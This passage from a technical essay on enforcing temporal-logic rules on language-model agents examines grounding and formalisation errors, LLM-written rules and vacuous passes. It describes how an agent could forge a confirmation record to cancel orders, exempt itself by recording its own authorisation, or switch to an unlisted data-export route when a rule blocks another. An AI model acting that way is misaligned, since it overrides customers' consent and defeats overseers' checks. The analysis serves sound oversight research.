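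Earlier systems applied LTL to the plans that language models write for robots, before the robots move. According to Elkoussy and Perez, the "safety chip" of Yang and colleagues translates constraints into LTL and removes unsafe plans. SELP enforces LTL rules while the model generates the plan. Ordinary LTL has no measure like robustness, so SELP can use only hard masks. Checking a plan can rule out forbidden steps, but the robot's actual movements may still differ from the plan.

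A robot that avoids every unsafe action may still never finish its task, as the lower completion rates in the table suggest. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore conditions on whole trajectories that complete the task within a fixed safety budget. Among these, it aims to choose each trajectory with probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β · reward − λ · safety cost)

When β and λ are both zero, this is exact conditioning on safe completion. Computing it would require the probability of every future, including how the environment responds, so the method approximates it by comparing a limited number of candidates.

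## When the formal rule differs from what was meant

A guarantee about Rule A means that the recorded events satisfy a formula. If the record contains an authentication that never happened, the agent can read a customer's file without breaking the rule. This is a grounding error, a mistake about whether an atom is true. A formalisation error happens earlier, when the rule's author writes a formula that does not match what they meant. Even a correct formula with correctly evaluated atoms prevents only the harm it describes, so every set of rules has limited coverage.

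### Whether the atoms are true

Suppose a program that labels the events in a session mislabels one event in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about 4.9 per cent of 50-event sessions contain a mislabelled event (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If it mislabels one in a hundred, the share is 39.5 per cent. Exact enforcement does not reduce these figures, because it takes the labels as given.

The damage depends on the direction of the error. If the program records a failed authentication as successful, the automaton for Rule A enters "authenticated" and never leaves it, so one wrong label permits every later read. If the program misses a real authentication, reads stay blocked only until the customer tries again. If it labels a general question as an open, Rule B requires closing a case that does not exist. The errors are unlikely to be independent when a customer deliberately looks for messages that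 the program misreads.

For many atoms this problem hardly arises. The runtime can identify which tool the agent has called, and a database lookup shows who owns an order. It is harder to establish whether a customer has agreed to something. τ-bench's retail policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to an order and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. To express this rule in Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which records the customer's approval in the trace.

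The agent itself calls action_confirmed. The sample rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier call of this tool with the name of the cancellation tool and the same order number, but it does not refer to the customer's messages. An agent that calls action_confirmed without asking, or after misreading a "no", therefore satisfies the rule and can cancel the order. The conformance score is computed from the same trace, so it would count such a session as compliant. The record also omits the reason for the cancellation, which the policy requires the customer to confirm. Kamath and colleagues do not discuss false records, and one cannot tell from their scores whether any occurred.

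The remedy is to let something other than the agent write the record. The runtime could show the customer the exact call the agent proposed, with a button to approve it, and record the click. The agent could not forge this approval or obtain it for a different order, although some customers would still click without reading.

Other atoms need a classifier, for instance to decide whether a customer's message is a complaint or whether a camera image shows a person. A second classifier or a human check can lower the error rate, but not to zero. The developer can also reduce one kind of error by allowing more of another. If the program accepts "authenticated" only at high confidence, it will wrongly permit fewer reads but wrongly refuse more.

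### Whether the formula matches the intention

A shop might want every refund to follow an authentication and then an approval. Kamath and colleagues warn that two Before rules joined by "and" do not express such a sequence. Their example for three tools that should run in the order P₀, P₁, P₂ is Before(P₀, P₁) ∧ Before(P₁, P₂), which they note unintentionally requires P₂ before every P₁. By their definition of Before, it also requires P₁ before every P₀, so the entire order is reversed. In the shop, the formula would require an approval before every authentication and a refund before every approval. It would permit an immediate refund without any checks and forbid the session the shop wanted.

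Swapping the tools gives Before(refund, approve) ∧ Before(approve, authenticate). Every refund now follows both steps in the right order, but the formula still forbids too much. It rejects any approval without an earlier authentication, even in a session with no refund. It also rejects the session "approve, authenticate, approve, refund" because of the first approval, although the refund itself had everything it needed. With f for a refund, a for an authentication and p for an approval, an LTLf formula that matches the intention is

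(¬f U (a ∧ (¬f U p))) ∨ G ¬f

People make mistakes like these regularly. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied them over two years in *Little Tricky Logic*. They gave written exercises to 147 students and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and asked another 11 students to think aloud while solving exercises. The participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether given traces satisfied given formulas. All three tasks produced errors, and the researchers' errors resembled the students'. Translating English into formulas, which anyone writing a rule has to do, produced the most.

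In one exercise, the task is to write a formula meaning that if x₁ is ever true, x₂ must always be true. The literal translation is F x₁ → G x₂. Let x₁ stand for "the customer reports fraud" and x₂ for "the account is frozen". Whoever writes this rule probably wants the account frozen from the report onwards, which is G(x₁ → G x₂). But if a report ever occurs, the literal formula requires the account to be frozen from the first event of the session, even if the report comes later. Since the agent cannot prevent a report, it could guarantee this formula only by freezing every customer's account at the start.

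### Translation by language models

Language models can now write the formulas, and their accuracy depends heavily on the text they translate. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that earlier tests made the task look easier than it is. Models often scored above 90 per cent on those tests, but the formulas typically contained placeholders, as in "prop1 until prop2". To make a rule usable, someone must also connect each placeholder to a condition that the system can check. Their test set, VLTL-Bench, includes this step. In one warehouse example, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass), and "the long chair" refers to the object named "bench" in the system.

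English and colleagues found that existing methods extracted the phrases and translated the logic accurately but struggled to match the phrases to conditions. They call this step "grounding" too, although it happens when someone writes the rule rather than while the agent runs. *GinSign* (2025) therefore reports two scores on the same test set. The first counts a formula as correct if its logical structure is right, and the second also requires each atom to refer to the right condition.

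If the model receives a list of atoms in advance, it avoids most of this difficulty. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, tested translation into LTLf under this condition. Their system, NeuroSTAR, generates several formulas and revises them where they disagree. The table compares it with the average result of the same models writing a formula from five examples, without the revision:

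| Test set | Without revision | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, clear timing only | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic sentences | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic sentences, clear timing only | 97.4% | 100% |

On two other test sets, NeuroSTAR reached 92.9 and 94.1 per cent, about five points more than the models without revision. Removing ambiguous sentences made the larger difference in the table. For example, an instruction to go first to one place, then to another and stay there leaves unclear whether the robot may pass through the second place beforehand. The test sets count only one reading as correct, so a model that chooses the other is marked wrong. Such ambiguous sentences made up 31 per cent of the two sets. A better translator cannot resolve the ambiguity, because only the person who wrote the instruction knows which reading is right.

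To test the system on real rules, Saha and colleagues also translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with nine for the robot instructions. A language model first listed 352 atoms. NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 sections, one of which was trivially true. For each of the other 106, the researchers took a shortest trace that broke the formula and judged whether it also broke the law. In 89 cases, or 84 per cent, the majority judged that it did.

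That test can expose a formula that is too strict but not one that is too weak. One published formula, which Saha and colleagues present as an example of the system's strengths, seems too weak. The law requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit and to stay there until it has passed. The formula expresses "as quickly as conditions permit" with the operator F, "eventually", so a driver who blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula.

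Missing atoms were the most common limitation. One section defines aggressive driving through several offences, including speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR translated it into G ¬aggressive_driving, which uses a single atom for the whole concept. The formula is correct if the atom is correct, but all the difficulty moves from formalising the rule to grounding the atom.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the list of tools and a worked example, and had it write Agent-C rules. They enforced these rules on Qwen3-8B in the ordinary retail tasks. Conformance was 100 per cent and utility was 42.1 per cent, the same as with the handwritten rules. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one benchmark and one agent model, and the tasks did not include the adversarial ones.

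The paper prints only one model-written rule in full, and it governs the tool that reads a customer's profile. The handwritten version requires the agent to have found the customer by email, or by name and zip code, and requires the profile to belong to that customer. The model's version omits the second condition, so an agent could authenticate one customer and read another's profile. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. Ordinary tasks probably wouldn't reveal the difference, because the customers in them ask about their own accounts.

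Another part of the same rule has almost no effect. It requires a successful profile lookup before each of six order tools, such as those for cancelling and exchanging, but it joins the six requirements with "or" instead of "and". Each requirement is vacuously true if the agent never uses that tool, and one true requirement makes the whole part true. An agent can therefore cancel an order without the lookup as long as it leaves any of the other five tools unused.

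### Finding the errors in a formula

Sometimes a rule should hold vacuously. Rule B does so in every session where the agent opens no case, and a session about a general question should pass. But such passes are not evidence that the agent closes the cases it opens. If an agent opened a case in only 3 of 1,000 compliant sessions, only those 3 show it closing one.

A vacuity check counts these observations by replacing part of the formula with "false" and testing whether the verdict changes. Replacing F c in G(o → F c) gives G ¬o. A session without an open satisfies both formulas, so its verdict did not depend on closing anything. In the session o, c, the replacement changes the verdict from true to false, so the requirement to close mattered there. The same check on the model-written rule would show that deleting the part with the six tools changes hardly any verdicts.

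Vacuous passes can badly distort a score. In an experiment by Elkoussy and Perez, refusals satisfied the rule that an answer may name only what a tool has returned. Under stricter instructions, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6 to 13.1 per cent, but only 3.4 per cent both passed and were correct. Across all models, 20.9 per cent of answers satisfied the rule, while 6.4 per cent passed when a language model judged whether the tool outputs supported each claim. A vacuity check would have separated the refusals from the supported answers, but it would not show whether a refusal was appropriate.

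Example traces can also reveal other kinds of errors. The two formulas for the fraud rule look similar, but a program can compile both into automata and search for the shortest trace on which they give different results. That trace has two events. In the first, the account is not frozen, and in the second, the customer reports fraud and the account is frozen. The author then only has to decide whether this session is acceptable, without interpreting nested operators.

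NeuroSTAR automates this procedure. Two language models, each run at two levels of randomness, propose four formulas. For each formula, the program looks for traces that only this formula accepts and traces that it rejects but another formula accepts. A language model judges whether each trace fits the English text, and the models that proposed the formulas revise them accordingly. In the main tests, the program chose at most five traces for each kind of disagreement, and each trace had at most five events, so an error that appears only in longer sessions could go unnoticed.

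Comparing automata also makes voting possible, because two formulas that look different count as votes for the same answer if they accept the same traces. If three translators each made mistakes independently in 10 per cent of cases, at least two would be wrong together in only 2.8 per cent. But their mistakes are not independent, because a misleading sentence tends to mislead all of them. When every generator gives an equivalent formula, no trace distinguishes them, and NeuroSTAR accepts the result without further checks. Saha and colleagues chose this because they found that the models were much more often right together than wrong together. The initial formulas were all equivalent for 86.7 per cent of the robot instructions but for only 25 per cent of the driving laws. Disagreement is a useful warning that a person should look at the text.

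Another approach learns the rule from recorded behaviour instead of from English. A solver receives examples of good and bad traces and searches for a short formula that separates them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends this method to faulty recordings by letting the solver correct a trace, changing the truth values of a limited number of atoms.

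They tested it on an air-conditioning system with the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step:

G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac)

In three of four tests, the solver learned G(ac → occupied), which means that the air conditioning never runs in an empty room. This formula reverses the intended implication and leaves out the temperature. An air conditioner that never switches on would satisfy it. In six tests of other rules, the solver reduced G ¬x, "x never happens", to ¬x, which applies only to the first event. None of the ten learned formulas was equivalent to the true one, although Fahim and colleagues found that their method generally came closer than earlier ones.

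Many different rules fit the same examples, and better solvers would not change that. If every recorded employee authenticates customers by email, the recordings fit both "authenticate by email" and "authenticate by any approved method". Only an example of another method, labelled as good or bad, could show which rule was meant. Learned formulas are therefore more useful as suggestions for an author than as rules to enforce directly.

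Most of these remedies rely on a person to approve the result, and people are not very good at this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether rules in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They also tended to approve, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on invalid ones. This bias is a problem in a safety review, whose main purpose is to find the invalid rules. Reviewing concrete sessions may be easier than reviewing formulas, but Greenman's participants made mistakes with traces too.

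### Harm that no rule covers

τ-bench's retail policy also forbids the agent to make up information or give subjective recommendations. The airline policy forbids it to offer compensation to a customer who has not complained and asked for it. An agent can break all of these requirements in an ordinary message, which rules about tool calls do not cover. If a classifier judged every message, the arithmetic of labelling errors would apply again.

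A permitted sequence of actions can also serve a bad purpose. The retail policy accepts a name and zip code as authentication, so a former partner who knows both can have the agent look up the customer's orders and cancel one. Every atom is true, every step is in order, and the formula expresses the policy correctly, but the policy's writers did not anticipate this case. Elkoussy and Perez point out more generally that following a harmful procedure perfectly does not make it safe. Their rules do not cover timing, use of resources, privacy or coordination between agents.

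Could a hard rule make matters worse by pushing an agent towards routes that nobody listed? The answer depends on how the agent chooses. Take an agent that answers a general question in 89 per cent of sessions and starts a data request in the other 11 per cent. In 10 per cent of all sessions it reads a record without authentication, and in 1 per cent it exports the same data with a reporting tool that no rule mentions. Enforcing Rule A then has these effects:

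| | Forbidden read | Unlisted export | General question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Exact conditioning | 0% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Masking | 0% | 11% | 89% |

Exact conditioning raises the probability of the unlisted export only slightly, because it scales all permitted sessions by the same factor. Masking acts after the agent has started the data request, when the export is the only option left, so the export becomes eleven times as common. Rejecting a tool call and asking for another has the same effect as masking if the agent's next choice follows its original preferences. The total leak rate falls sharply with exact conditioning but stays at 11 per cent with masking.

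An agent that searches for the action with the highest reward will switch to the best action the rule still allows. If the forbidden read is worth 10 points, the export 9 and everything else less, the agent always chooses the read until the rule blocks it, and then always chooses the export. The better the agent is at finding alternatives, the less protection a list of forbidden actions provides. This holds even if the agent has no wish to evade the rule, as long as an unlisted action also serves its goal.

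The experiments on agents give, at best, indirect evidence about whether models shift to routes that the rules don't list. In the examples from Kamath and colleagues, models took the route the developers wanted after a call was rejected. The models that Elkoussy and Perez tested rarely persisted with a blocked call. But the zero rate of harm under Agent-C could not have revealed such a shift, because full conformance to the rules automatically makes that rate zero.

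Models seem to take shortcuts when the prescribed procedure is laborious. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the violations in their unenforced runs to models that answered from memory or combined calls they should have made one after another. The refusals under strict instructions also satisfied the rule in a way its writers had not wanted. Neither finding shows that a hard rule caused the behavior. A proper test would give an agent a valuable goal, a forbidden route to it and a harmful route that the rules don't cover, and compare how often the agent takes the harmful route with and without enforcement.

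Developers can reduce unlisted routes by reversing the default, so that the runtime permits only listed tools in listed sequences. In the example, the reporting tool would be unavailable until someone had considered it. This works best for agents with narrow tasks. A general assistant with access to a web browser or a programming language can do the same thing in so many ways that a list of permitted actions would either leave gaps or make the assistant useless. Permitted tools can also have harmful uses, as the case of the former partner shows.

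### Whether an imperfect rule is worth enforcing

The main argument for exact enforcement despite these gaps is that developers can inspect and repair a written rule. A developer can find the missing condition in the model-written profile rule by reading a single page, and adding it closes the gap for every future session and every model that runs under the rule. A program can also compare automata for the old and new versions and list sessions on which they differ, so the developer can check that the repair does not block legitimate work. If a trained model had the same weakness, the developer would have to retrain it and measure again, without knowing whether the weakness had disappeared or only become rarer.

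Exact enforcement also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If a customer's data leaks even though the enforcement worked, then an atom had the wrong truth value, the formula was wrong, or no rule covered the event. Each of these needs a different repair. If the rule holds only most of the time, the leak might also be one of the expected violations, and it could be dismissed without further investigation.

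Critics can reply that the word "guarantee" discourages people from checking the rules. The model-written rules scored 100 per cent for conformance even though one of them let an agent read other customers' profiles. The bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues found suggests that reviewers would not reliably catch such a rule. This is a serious objection to how people report results, but a weaker one to enforcement itself. A developer can publish the rules next to the score and measure harm using a definition that does not depend on the rules.

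Rigidity is a harder problem. A customer whose email account has been stolen may urgently want to stop a payment but be unable to authenticate. A human employee could freeze the account first and verify the customer's identity later, but a program that enforces "authenticate before any action" will refuse. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can also leave a system in an inconsistent state. If an agent has cancelled a traveller's old flight and a rule then blocks the new booking, the traveller has no flight.

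Lawmakers deal with unforeseen situations partly by writing exceptions. Saha and colleagues found "unless" clauses in 22.6 per cent of the driving laws they examined and "except" clauses in 30.2 per cent. The law on emergency vehicles, for example, lets a police officer direct drivers otherwise. A formal rule can contain the same kind of exception, with an atom such as "a supervisor has authorised this action". The guarantee then depends on who can make that atom true. If the agent can record the authorisation itself, as with action_confirmed, it can exempt itself from the rule. If only a supervisor can record it, the rule remains enforceable, but the customer with the stolen email account has to wait until a supervisor is available.
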